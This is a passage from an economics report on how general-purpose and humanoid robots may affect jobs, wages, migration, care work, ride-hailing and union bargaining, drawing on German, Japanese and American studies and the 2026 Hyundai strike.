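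The second row shows why a saving just above zero is bad for workers. If a warehouse replaced 100 packers, who earn a total of $6 million a year, with robots that did the same packing for $5.92 million, the packers would lose $6 million in pay and the company would save $80,000. That is far too little to lower its delivery prices noticeably, so customers would order no more than before and the company would have no reason to hire for other tasks.

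Few managers would replace 100 people to save 1.3%. The robots might break down, and Gartner advises that humanoid pilots suit companies that can tolerate high risk. If firms wait until they expect to save 20% or 30%, adoption will skip most of the stage in which robots displace workers but barely lower costs. Even at a 30% saving, the productivity effect would offset only about half of the displacement, so in this model the early years of adoption would still be harmful, though less so than in the extreme case.

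### Aging, minimum wages and industrial policy

Employers also buy robots when workers become scarcer or more expensive. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries whose workforces aged faster adopted more industrial robots. Aging alone accounted for about 35% of the differences in adoption between countries. They argue that middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so when there are fewer of them, their wages rise and replacing them with robots saves more money. American commuting zones that aged faster also had more robot integrators.

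Aging should increase the adoption of general-purpose robots too, perhaps in more occupations, since an aging country is short of warehouse workers and cleaners as well as welders. This effect is hard to see in the 2026 figures because most buyers wanted a robot to study or exhibit. A better test will be whether Japan and Germany, which have older workforces than the United States, put more humanoids to work per employee than it does once the machines are reliable.

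Minimum wages affect W directly. Ignoring taxes and benefits, suppose a robot does a worker-hour of output for $15 and the minimum wage is also $15, so the robot saves nothing. Raising the minimum wage by 10%, to $16.50, increases the saving to 9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that an increase of that size raises the number of American manufacturing plants adopting robots by 8%. The effect is modest, partly because few plants bought robots in the first place.

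Adoption of general-purpose robots could respond more strongly to the minimum wage than adoption of industrial robots did. Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers, many of whom earned well above the minimum wage. Mobile robots are meant to do jobs such as shelf stocking and cleaning, which more often pay close to it. A study of plants that imported industrial robots cannot measure the response for general-purpose robots.

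Chinese industrial policy has probably influenced humanoid robots more so far than aging or wages have. Fortune reports that makers receive massive state support, in line with the 2026–2030 five-year plan. The state also creates demand through data-collection centers, which buy robots to train models. These purchases let makers build thousands of robots and learn to make them cheaply before any employer saves money by using one.

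Subsidies for employers can make a robot profitable for the firm even when it is wasteful for the economy. The UBTech robot on one shift costs $32 per worker-hour of output, compared with $30 for a person. With a $5 subsidy, the firm pays $27 and saves 10% by laying off the worker, although the work now costs $2 more in total. Workers are then displaced while productivity falls, which is worse for employment than any case in the table. Provincial subsidies may have added to the losses that Giuntella and colleagues found in Chinese cities.

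Investors have doubts about the industry despite state support. Investment fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June 2026 to 8.7 billion in October, according to figures from the Chinese business magazine Caixin cited by Modern Robotics & A.I. Chinese regulators have also slowed a rush of stock market listings by humanoid robot companies, and Boston Dynamics has shelved its own listing, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026). Less investment could delay better robots, or it could push makers toward customers who pay for useful work.

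American policy now works against adoption. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which must authorize wireless devices before they are sold, stopped authorizing new models of foreign-made mobile robots. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) explains that models already authorized can stay on sale and that makers can seek approval if they move production to the United States. If the rule lasts until 2030, IDC expects American humanoid sales to be 41% below its earlier forecast in 2027 and 58% below in 2030. American makers would not fill the gap quickly because they depend on Chinese motors and batteries and will not reach mass production before the end of 2028.

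China will also restrict trade, requiring export licenses for large legged robots, robot joints and robot software from December 29, 2026. If both policies last, humanoids will probably affect Chinese and European workplaces before American ones. But the American rule exempts fixed industrial arms, so an American factory could still buy a foreign arm and run it with a robot foundation model. Counts of humanoids would not include that arm.

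### The price and reliability that would settle the dispute

Forecasts of humanoid robot adoption differ by years. In *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), IDC forecast 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. Six months later, it raised that forecast to more than 750,000. Marco Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, expects humanoids to take off commercially only after 2032, and only if they become reliable, pay for themselves and face clearer rules. Wang forecasts just over 700,000 shipments for real-world work in 2035, at an average price of about $21,000, only 28% below the current average.

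The cost formula can make "reliable" and "pay for themselves" more exact if it includes the people who help the robot:

S = 1 − (R + H) / (v × W)

H is the cost of human help for each hour the robot runs. At a wage of $30 an hour, each minute of help costs 50 cents. The robot that costs $10 an hour and works at half speed saves a third of the labor cost if it needs no help, but nothing if it needs ten minutes of help an hour.

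Digit's accuracy at Schaeffler illustrates how much mistakes can reduce the saving from using a robot. Suppose a robot moves 60 totes an hour and a person needs five minutes to correct each mistake. At 98% accuracy, the robot makes 1.2 mistakes an hour, which cost $3 to correct and reduce the saving from 33% to 13%. At 99.5% accuracy, the mistakes cost 75 cents an hour and the saving is 28%. A success rate that looks excellent in a demonstration can therefore be too low for a warehouse.

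An unsubsidized employer would want a half-speed robot in place of a $30-an-hour worker only if it cost less than $15 an hour, including setup, repairs and human help. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the robot would raise employment only if it cost less than about $5.60 an hour, or $10 if cheaper setup reduced the required cost saving to 33%. At full human speed, each limit doubles.

If customers at several ordinary sites ran robots on two shifts for a year and reported an all-in cost well below $15 at half speed, that would show that Brooks is wrong to expect decades of slow adoption. The figures would have to come from customers because makers choose which trials to publicize. Large repeat orders from unsubsidized warehouse companies would be nearly as strong evidence, because a company that has run the robots for a year knows what they cost. If the BMW and GXO projects are still pilots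 in 2029, and fewer than 20 companies have moved beyond pilots, as Gartner predicts, RethinkX's claim that robots are close to the cost of human labor will look badly mistaken.

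## Whether service jobs can still absorb displaced workers

General-purpose robots will shift jobs without destroying them only if displaced workers find other work, mostly in services. In the United States, this adjustment worked poorly for industrial robots. The robots did not lead people to leave the affected areas, and those who stayed became less likely to advance to better-paid occupations. Some service employers now use robots too. Japanese nursing homes that adopted them employed more people, mostly on temporary or part-time contracts, while ride-hailing drivers in American cities with robotaxis complete fewer trips per hour. The larger risk is that robots and office AI will spread together, and warehouses, taxi services and offices will cut hiring at the same time.

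### Moving away

Economists have traditionally expected migration to even out local job losses, as people move from towns that lose work to places that have more. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, tested this in the 722 American commuting zones from 1990 to 2015, using the same kind of exposure measure and European instrument as Acemoglu and Restrepo. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of a zone's working-age population by 0.78 percentage points per decade, compared with average growth of 9.3%.

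The population of the exposed zones grew more slowly because fewer people moved in. Tax records from 2000 to 2015 show no increase in people moving out, and moves out to places less than 300 miles away fell. Each robot reduced the number of working-age people moving in by about four. House prices fell by about 3.5%, relative to other zones, for each additional robot per thousand workers.

Migration therefore did little for the people whose jobs robots took over. They were no more likely to leave the area, but people who might have moved there went elsewhere. A 1% fall in employment among people with at least some college education went with a 0.60% fall in their local population, compared with 0.27% for people without any college. Fewer newcomers meant less competition for the remaining jobs, but also fewer customers for local businesses.

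Faber and colleagues compared robots with Chinese imports, which hit American factories in the same years. A typical difference between zones in exposure to imports lowered manufacturing employment by 5.4% per decade, compared with 1.4% for robots. Yet imports did not reduce population, because jobs outside factories held up. In zones that already had many service jobs, service employment grew and more people moved in. But robots reduced service jobs too, as Acemoglu and Restrepo had found, including jobs in business and professional services.

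In the economists' model, the size of the cost saving can explain why imports and robots affect service jobs differently. Firms that save a lot can expand and buy more services, and plausible differences in savings are large enough to account for the whole gap. If so, service jobs are most likely to absorb displaced workers where general-purpose robots are much cheaper than people and where services are already a large part of the local economy.

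### Moving up

Workers can keep a job and still lose the prospect of a better one. In *Career Values for Labor Markets* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), four economists measured this loss with what they call "career value", the earnings that a person can expect over a lifetime from starting in a given occupation. In simplified form:

V(o) = w(o) + β × Σ P(o→o′) × V(o′)

Here w(o) is the wage in occupation o, P(o→o′) is the chance of being in occupation o′ a year later, and β is slightly below 1 because people value future money less than present money. The sum includes the case where the worker stays in occupation o.

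Suppose an assembler earns $40,000 and has a 30% chance of becoming a supervisor on $60,000 within five years, so their expected pay in five years is $46,000. If robots halve the number of supervisor openings, the chance falls to 15% and expected pay to $43,000. Employment and wage statistics don't show this change, because nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

*Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that one more robot per thousand workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and one-third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations. Petrova and colleagues estimated the chances of moving between occupations from more than 18 million American resumes covering 2000 to 2017, combined them with official wage data, and used European robot adoption as an instrument.

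Most of the decline came from moves between employers. For American workers who had relied on changing employers to get ahead, these moves more often led to similar or lower pay. In Germany, by contrast, many factory workers moved into better-paid occupations at their own plant.

Robots explain only a small part of the national decline in mobility. Between 2000 and 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, but worsening chances of promotion took away $12,500. One robot per thousand workers accounts for roughly $1,100 of that loss. According to Faber and colleagues, the United States added about 1.5 robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2015. Even if all of them had arrived after 2000 and the local estimate applied to the whole country, they would explain about 13% of the decline.

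Career values fell by similar amounts for people with and without degrees. Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience had the largest losses in their career paths. Petrova and colleagues suggest that these workers have invested in skills for one path, while younger workers can still change direction and older ones are harder to replace. Men lost about one and a half times as much as women. Robots made women more likely than men to lose management jobs, but women also responded by getting more education.

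Retraining may be least common where people need it most. College attendance rises and falls with career values in an area. The effect is modest: a typical difference in career values changes the share of people with a college education by 1.1 percentage points. This pattern contrasts with the German finding that young people in counties exposed to robots became more likely to earn a degree. The American estimate concerns career prospects in general, so it does not show that robots alone kept anyone out of college.

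The resumes also overrepresent finance, computing and management jobs and underrepresent construction, transport and hospitality, so the data are thinnest for many of the workers whom general-purpose robots could displace. The economists used average wages for each occupation in each state, which hide pay cuts for people who stay in the same occupation. People who have stopped looking for work may not post a resume.

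### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Nursing homes provide some of the best evidence on what happens when robots enter a service industry. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 Japanese homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26% used robots, most often monitors that detect when a resident has fallen or gotten out of bed. Others had machines that help staff lift residents, help residents move around or keep them company.

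Nursing homes that cannot find staff have more reason to buy robots and also have fewer workers, so the researchers used regional subsidies as an instrument for robot adoption. From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures used central government money to subsidize care robots, typically paying half the cost, up to about $1,000 per robot. The number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidize ranged from none to more than one per nursing home.

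The researchers used these plans to predict which homes had robots, then compared staffing between homes with high and low predicted adoption. They adjusted for residents' needs, management, wages, aging and other subsidies. Prefectures with and without robot subsidies had similar labor markets beforehand, which supports the method.

| Staff | Average number per home | Effect of adopting robots |
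|---|---|---|
| All staff | 80 | +26% |
| Care workers | 42 | +28% |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | about 12 | roughly doubled |
| Nurses | 8 | +39% |
| Nurses on non-regular contracts | about 2.5 | +78% |

All of the growth came from non-regular contracts, which are temporary or flexible, often part-time, and carry fewer benefits. The estimates for regular staff were negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. About a third of all managers described keeping staff as a problem, but managers of homes with robots were less likely to do so.

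The retention result is easier to believe than the staffing result. Lifting residents injures staff, and 14% of care workers who quit cited back pain, so a machine that reduces the strain gives staff a reason to stay. But a 26% increase in staff means about 21 extra people in an average home, which is a lot to attribute to a few bed monitors. The homes were nearly full and the government sets their prices, so they could not have cut prices to attract more residents. Their revenue also grew no faster than that of other homes, so it is unclear how they would have paid 21 more people.

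Part-time work is the most likely explanation. If a home replaces six full-time workers with twelve half-time ones, its headcount rises by six while total hours stay the same. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral. The data therefore do not fully support the title of Shorenstein APARC's Stanford summary, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*.

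Earlier versions of the study add to the doubt. According to an event description from Stanford HAI, one version found little effect on overall staffing and higher turnover among regular care workers. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. Growth in non-regular work appears in every version, so it is the most reliable staffing result.

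A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), followed Japanese nursing homes from 2020 to 2022 and found that employment and retention rose as homes adopted robots. It also found that staff spent more of their effort on "human touch" tasks, and that there were fewer pressure ulcers and less use of restraints. According to a Cato Institute brief, however, robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls. These are correlations, and better-run homes may both adopt robots and provide better care.

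Both studies concern machines that do one part of a care worker's job, in an industry short of staff. Japanese care employers have about twice as many job openings per applicant as the average employer. A general-purpose robot that could lift, wash and dress a resident on its own would take over much more of the job, and these results are weak evidence of how care homes would respond.

### Warehouses and robotaxis

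Warehouse jobs matter to displaced factory workers because they require similar physical skills and often no degree. Public evidence on humanoids in warehouses comes mostly from pilots, such as Digit's work in Georgia, which measure how many crates the robots moved but not what happened to the staff. Two of the conditions that probably protected nursing home jobs are weaker in warehouses. Warehouse prices can fall, which might bring in more orders, but customers have no preference for a human packer.

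Ride-hailing, a common fallback for displaced workers, offers better evidence because robotaxis already compete with human drivers. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues) found that displaced workers considered driving for services such as Uber much more attractive than driving a taxi. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency count of about 8,000 robotaxis operating in roughly 20 cities worldwide at the end of 2025. Quartz reported that Waymo, the largest American operator, expected to pass a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Fortune put Waymo's weekly rides at more than half a million in November.

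Gridwise (2026), a company that tracks drivers' earnings, compared five cities with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the whole country. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the number of trips human drivers completed per hour fell by 5.3% in the five cities and 2.6% nationwide.

Reported earnings for Uber and Lyft drivers have risen in San Francisco but fallen in Los Angeles. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, with data through mid-2026, reports that the typical platform fee in San Francisco, the part of the fare that Uber or Lyft keeps, fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip. The typical fare stayed at $16.95, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. In Los Angeles, the fee rate fell by only 3.3%. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that drivers there have worked less and earned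 less overall since Waymo arrived.

The platforms may have given up some of their own income to keep drivers where robotaxis were taking passengers. But cutting fees in San Francisco to zero would give drivers at most another $1.64 per trip. Gridwise also warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities. Average earnings can also rise if the drivers with the least work quit. Abraham and colleagues found that when ride-hailing reached taxi markets, low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to quit, while high earners mostly stayed.

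Robotaxis create some work. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, reports that former drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. Researcher Leah Kaplan says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that it is easy to forget what drivers provided besides driving. Other staff take over some of that work, but neither report establishes how many jobs replace each driver's. Depot jobs may also suit fewer people, because many ride-hailing drivers have another job and a fixed cleaning shift is harder to fit around it.

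Drivers could also lose income well before robotaxis replace them. A working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, summarized in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that a badly managed mix of human drivers and robotaxis can lower drivers' incomes and worsen service.

### Robots and office AI at the same time

In Germany, many of the young people who no longer went into factories found work in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. Now AI software can do some of the IT work, and mobile robots are meant to take on cleaning and security patrols.

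Employers can close off these alternatives without laying anyone off. Suppose a region has 60,000 service jobs: 30,000 in offices, 20,000 in manual services such as warehousing and driving, and 10,000 in care. Each year 10% of the staff retire or leave the region, which creates 6,000 openings. School leavers and other newcomers take 5,000 of them, and displaced factory workers can compete for the remaining 1,000. The table shows what happens if employers fill a fifth of the openings in manual services, in offices or in both with machines instead of new hires.

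| Scenario | Openings in a year | Left for displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| No automation in services | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Robots in manual services | 5,600 | 600 |
| AI in offices | 5,400 | 400 |
| Both | 5,000 | 0 |

Some openings remain with either technology alone, but none remain with both. To make up the difference, care employers would have to create 1,000 jobs, an increase of 10% in one year. The example assumes that automation creates no new service jobs, and whether it does is the main point in dispute.

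Office AI could also harm workers whose tasks it does not take over. Petrova and colleagues argue that office workers whose tasks AI takes over may compete for other positions and disrupt career ladders across the service economy. If AI reduces the number of junior jobs, fewer people will get the experience that senior jobs require. The economists also noted in February 2026 that there was no evidence yet of major labor market disruption.

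Software spreads faster than machines, so office workers displaced by software might be looking for manual jobs while robots are still uncommon. More applicants would push down manual wages, which would slow the spread of robots by making them less worthwhile.

### Care work as a way out

The argument that displaced workers will still find jobs depends mostly on care work. Old people need care where they live, so employers cannot move the work abroad, and nearly every region needs more of it as its population ages. Japan's government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Anthropic's index also gives nursing a low score for how much of the work today's robots can do.

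People may also want a human to do this work. Eggleston and colleagues cite a review of research in which nursing staff welcomed robots for lifting and routine tasks but objected to robots that bathe, feed or comfort residents. Family caregivers in Hungary were also hesitant about robots doing intimate tasks. This evidence is limited because staff have an interest in keeping the work, and few of the people asked had a good robot to compare with a person. Some facilities already use feeding robots and automated baths, which some residents may prefer because they can then eat or wash without a person's help.

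Robots might open care work to more people. A 55-year-old former machinist who could not lift residents all day might manage the job if a robot did the lifting. But managers may overestimate how much robots help. In a 2020 survey, 72% of Japanese nursing home managers agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress, but in a government survey, 42% of workers who had used these robots said they reduced the psychological burden.

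Low pay is a larger obstacle. Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage. A former welder who takes a care job can end up much poorer. Raising pay would attract more workers, but public insurance sets the prices that Japanese nursing homes charge. The number of care jobs and their pay therefore depend heavily on how much governments are willing to spend.

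### What service employment would have to show

The first requirement for services to absorb displaced workers is that total paid hours in services rise by at least as much as hours fall in the jobs that robots take over. Headcounts alone are not enough to establish this. German counties lost 1.7 factory jobs per robot and gained 2.0 jobs elsewhere, but if the factory jobs had been 40 hours a week and the other jobs 20, the counties would have replaced only 40 of every 68 lost hours.

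Researchers would also need to know who gets the new jobs. If school leavers and newcomers from other regions take them, as happened in Germany, total employment can recover while displaced workers remain unemployed. Researchers could use linked employment records to find out how many displaced workers get service jobs within, say, two years, and what share of their former pay they earn. They could also check whether people in entry-level service jobs still advance to better ones. Studies that report only the share of residents with a job could miss part of the loss, because robots in the United States also reduced the number of people moving into affected areas.

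Growth in care jobs alone would be weak evidence that service jobs can still absorb displaced workers, since an aging population raises demand for care with or without robots. A fairer test would compare regions that are aging at the same rate but adopting general-purpose robots at different speeds. If service hours and pay grow as fast in the early adopters as in the late ones, service jobs can still absorb displaced workers. If the early adopters lose more hours in warehouses, driving and offices than they gain in care, service jobs are no longer absorbing the losses.

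## What unions and labor law change

Factories in German regions with weak unions lost about three times as large a share of their jobs per robot as factories in regions with strong unions, although the estimates are imprecise. A later study of individual plants found that elected employee councils helped production workers keep their jobs when their plants adopted robots. But strong unions may give employers a reason to buy robots. The first large strike over general-purpose robots, at Hyundai in South Korea, ended in August 2026. Workers won higher pay and a promise of 500 new hires, but no veto over the machines. Workers in warehouses, care and cleaning usually have much less protection.

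### Union strength and factory jobs in Germany

Dauth and colleagues measured union strength as the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993, just before the period they studied, so the robots that arrived later cannot have influenced this measure. The figures came from a household survey too small to describe single counties, so they calculated them for 96 larger regions. They divided the counties at the median into 199 with stronger unions and 203 with weaker ones. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers on factory jobs in each group, as a percentage of factory employment in 1994.

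| Situation in 1994 | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| At another factory in the county | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Not yet in the labor market | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Everyone else | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.26 | −0.75 |

The total differs by 0.50 points, and more than half of that comes from young people, who found far fewer factory openings where unions were weak. This difference could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an uncertainty about as large as the difference itself.

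Strongly unionized regions might also have differed in other ways that explain the results, such as having larger plants with more jobs to move people into, or different local attitudes toward layoffs. The results were similar when Dauth and colleagues controlled for differences between federal states, and when an earlier version of the study used votes for the Social Democrats in the 1980s in place of union membership. But places with many union members also tended to vote Social Democrat, so voting is not an independent test. The economists do not claim that unions caused the difference.

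If stronger unions did cause the smaller job losses, they could explain much of the gap in factory jobs between Germany and the United States. Germany's average loss of 0.47% corresponds to 1.7 factory jobs per robot. Using the same conversion, German counties with stronger unions lost about 0.9 jobs per robot and those with weaker unions lost about 2.7, which is within the American range of two to three. Unions would explain less of the larger gap outside factories. Workers who keep their jobs keep spending in local shops, but most of the new German service jobs were in business services, which have no obvious connection to unions.

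A country's wage level might also explain part of the gap. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) found that robots increased employment in most European countries, mainly because fewer workers lost or left their jobs. Young and old workers benefited in countries with lower labor costs.

### How works councils protect existing workers

A works council is elected by employees to represent them in their own workplace. German workers can elect one in any plant with at least five permanent employees, and about 40% of the workforce has one. A council can veto a dismissal, and only a labor court can overrule it. Managers also have to consult the council about new technology and get its consent on matters such as working hours. Councils have no mandate to bargain over wages, but they can influence a worker's pay grade.

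Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied what difference works councils make when a plant installs its first robot. Their sample was 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, about half of them at plants that adopted robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker at an adopting plant with a similar worker at a plant without robots, in the same industry and with the same council status, and followed both for three years after the robots arrived.

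In plants with a works council, robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay. In plants without one, robots did not improve retention, and workers' chance of having a job anywhere fell by about 1 point, or about 3 points for those aged 55 or over. ZEW's *Technologisation*, a summary from one of the research institutes involved, adds that pay in easily automated jobs fell by about 3.5% after robots arrived, and that councils prevented this.

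Retraining is part of the explanation. Plants with councils already trained a larger share of their staff than plants without them. The gap was about 5 percentage points, and it widened to about 15 around the time the robots arrived. Plants with councils also bought better robots, and their productivity grew faster afterward. They were no less likely to adopt robots, according to Böckler Impuls (2025), the magazine of a union-linked foundation.

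Protection can go together with higher productivity because the council mainly stops robot purchases that save little money. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and a robot would do the same job for $54,000, saving $18,000 over three years. If the council makes the company spend $20,000 on severance pay or on retraining the worker for another job, the robot is not worth buying. A robot that does the job for $40,000 a year saves $60,000 over three years and is still worth buying. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the purchases with small savings do workers the most harm.

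The company can also avoid the $20,000 by waiting. About 12% of the production workers in the study left their plant within three years, so a plant could remove roughly one job in eight over that period without dismissing anybody. The loss then falls on people who would have been hired. *Unions and Automation Risk*, which used data on individual workplaces, found that automation can increase the hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel out this gain. In the German regional figures, however, young people lost fewer factory openings where unions were strong. Dismissal rules probably shift much of the job loss to newcomers, but it is unclear whether strong unions increase their share.

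In a policy summary of their study, Findeisen and colleagues report that works councils also limited the earnings gains of better-paid staff outside production. Councils made little difference where replacements were hard to find, because companies there already had reason to keep their workers.

Plants with councils are usually larger and more productive, and matching workers by plant size and pay cannot remove every difference in management. The comparison is still better evidence than the regional one because it follows individual workers at plants known to have installed robots.

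### Whether strong unions speed up automation

Unions could also speed up the adoption of robots by making workers more expensive. Presidente (2022) found that countries with labor-friendly institutions invested more in industrial robots, in both rich and developing economies. The relationship was stronger in industries with high sunk costs, meaning money a company cannot get back once it is spent. A carmaker cannot easily resell a plant, so a union that threatens to stop the line can claim a larger share of the profits. Economists call this problem "holdup", and robots can reduce it because they don't strike.

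An earlier summary, *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2020), goes further and suggests that policies to strengthen workers' bargaining power might reduce their job opportunities. Higher robot adoption alone does not imply fewer jobs, since Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States and did not lose jobs overall. Differences between countries could also have other explanations, such as how fast their workforces are aging.

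The evidence on works councils is compatible with the evidence on holdup because a council's main power is over dismissals. Higher wages increase the savings from every robot, as American research on minimum wages suggests. Dismissal costs reduce those savings only when a robot replaces a current employee. A union that wins higher pay without job protection could therefore speed up displacement.

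### The Hyundai strike

Early in 2026, Hyundai Motor's parent group announced that it would gradually introduce Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, on major production lines in South Korea and abroad. The first robots are due at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028. They will start with repetitive logistics work and move to assembly by the end of the decade.

Hyundai Motor's union demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" in its 2026 wage talks, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) describes the union as seeking a veto over the robots and reports that 92% voted in June to authorize a strike. Lee puts the vote in favor at more than 86% of all members, so the 92% is probably a share of votes cast.

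Hyundai's workers began striking in July by leaving their shifts two hours early. Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won't Strike, So Hyundai's Workers Did It First* lists their demands as talks before any robots arrived, protection of workers' income, and retirement at 65 instead of 60. In August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By then each member had stopped work for 60 hours, and the company had lost about 55,200 vehicles of production, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

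The two sides reached a tentative agreement on August 25. Union members approved it on August 31 with 62% in favor, according to the Korean news report *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (헤럴드경제, 2026). The table compares the demands with the terms, drawing also on *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026).

| Union demand | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Talks before robots arrive, or a veto | Hyundai will share information on new projects and respond to industry changes jointly with the union |
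| Guaranteed jobs as automation expands | 500 new technical workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |
| Retirement at 65 | Only if the law changes |
| Bonus of 30% of the previous year's net profit | 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 shares |

Hyundai also agreed to raise base pay by 100,000 won a month and to drop ten damages claims against the union. The union got information and a promise of consultation on robots, but the reported terms include neither a veto nor a job guarantee. Hyundai said the union accepted that robotics and physical AI were essential to the company's survival.

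The promised hiring is small for a union of almost 40,000 members. If careers last about 35 years and members' ages are evenly spread, roughly 1,100 people retire each year, so 500 hires would replace less than a quarter of the people who retire in two years. Hyundai may hire others, but the agreement allows it to shrink the workforce as people retire, as German plants did. Raising the retirement age would protect current members and delay openings for younger people by up to five years.

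The outcome is also consistent with Presidente's argument, since an expensive settlement and a long stoppage both strengthen the case for buying machines. The union values the agreement at around 40 million won (about $29,000) per member, which is close to the average price of a humanoid shipped in the first half of 2026, though Atlas may well cost more. Pay was a major part of the dispute, however, so the strike is a poor measure of how much workers would give up for control over robots.

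### The United Auto Workers and GM

In the United States, the United Auto Workers (UAW) has made similar demands, but none of its contract negotiations has yet centered on them. Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* reports that at the union's June 2026 convention, its president, Shawn Fain, described AI and robotics as a growing threat to jobs. The union wants workers to share the gains from higher productivity, and it wants guarantees that new technology will not simply mean fewer jobs. Carmakers reply that automation keeps their factories competitive, especially against Chinese companies.

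A dispute at General Motors' Factory Zero in Detroit shows how little the current contract does. GM laid off more than 1,000 workers there as demand for electric vehicles weakened, then added about 50 collaborative robots that attach parts to vehicles. According to Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant*, the head of the local union, James Cotton, told a Detroit newspaper that the robots were taking members' jobs. GM says the robots improve safety and keep the plant flexible. The union has filed grievances (formal complaints under the contract), but only after the robots arrived.

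The robots cannot have caused most of the layoffs. Even if each of the 50 robots did the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for industrial robots, they would replace only 150 workers. They matter more for future employment, because the plant will need fewer people if production recovers. Collaborative robots are ordinary robot arms, so the case is an early test of the contract, not of general-purpose robots.

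The contract has a section on advanced technology, but Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, argues that the union will have to deal with that section more forcefully. The union's next chance to do so is in negotiations in 2028, the year Atlas is due in Georgia.

### Workplaces with few unions

General-purpose robots could spread through workplaces where none of these protections exist. Service workers are hard to organize because many work for small firms, in insecure jobs that they soon leave, according to *Robots restructuring and union retreat*, from the labor economics institute IZA. Even in Germany, where the right to a works council also covers service firms, only 9% of workers in plants with five to 50 employees had one in 2015, compared with 89% in plants with more than 500.

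Industrial robots have added to this problem by moving jobs out of unionized factories and into services. IZA attributes the fall in European union membership mainly to this shift, not to factory workers leaving their unions. *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) also found that robots reduced union membership in the United States between 2004 and 2014. The institutions that may have softened the effects of industrial robots are therefore weaker as general-purpose robots arrive.

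High staff turnover would make dismissal rules less useful even if they covered everyone. If half of a cleaning company's 100 employees leave each year, the company could replace 50 with robots in a year without dismissing anybody. The German plants would have needed more than a decade to lose half their workers this way. In care, staff shortages may protect workers better than any rule, but the jobs that Japanese nursing homes added after adopting robots were the least secure kind.

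Renting robots by the hour would weaken protection further. A hospital that hires a cleaning contractor with robots does not dismiss any of its own staff, so its council has no dismissals to veto. The jobs disappear at the previous contractor when it loses the business. Employers could also bring in rented robots during a strike, if the machines could learn the work in a few hours. That would reduce a union's power to stop production, which gave Hyundai's workers their leverage. Robots are not yet reliable enough to fill in for strikers this way.

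One advantage of renting, for workers, is that a company can more easily go back to employing people if the robots disappoint. Renting also ties up less money, which weakens the holdup motive for automating.

### Evidence that would show whether agreements work

Hyundai offers an unusually good comparison if it puts the same robot into factories in Georgia and South Korea, because the Korean agreement does not cover the American plant. Researchers would need the number of Atlas robots at each site, and data on hiring, departures and pay by age and occupation, for several years before and after the robots arrive. If Korean workers stay at the company and move into better jobs while hiring falls, the German pattern has recurred. If employment changes in the same way at both sites, the agreement probably made little difference. Wages and car sales also differ between the countries, so researchers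 should compare each site with similar factories in the same country that have no Atlas robots.

Researchers could also use Hyundai's records to test whether the promise to share information matters, by checking whether the union learned of each project early enough to change it and whether any project did change. Five hundred new hires would prove little unless the company would otherwise have hired fewer people.

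American union elections could provide stronger evidence about warehouses. Workplaces where 51% of workers vote for a union are probably much like those where 49% do, apart from the result, so researchers could compare robot purchases, dismissals and hiring at the two groups over the following years. More robots at the unionized sites would support Presidente's argument. Similar numbers of robots, but fewer dismissals and more training at the unionized sites, would suggest that what works councils did in German factories can work in services too. Researchers should count only sites where the union later won a contract, or at least report them separately, because a union without a contract has little power over how managers use robots.

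## How robots affected voting, and whether that would recur

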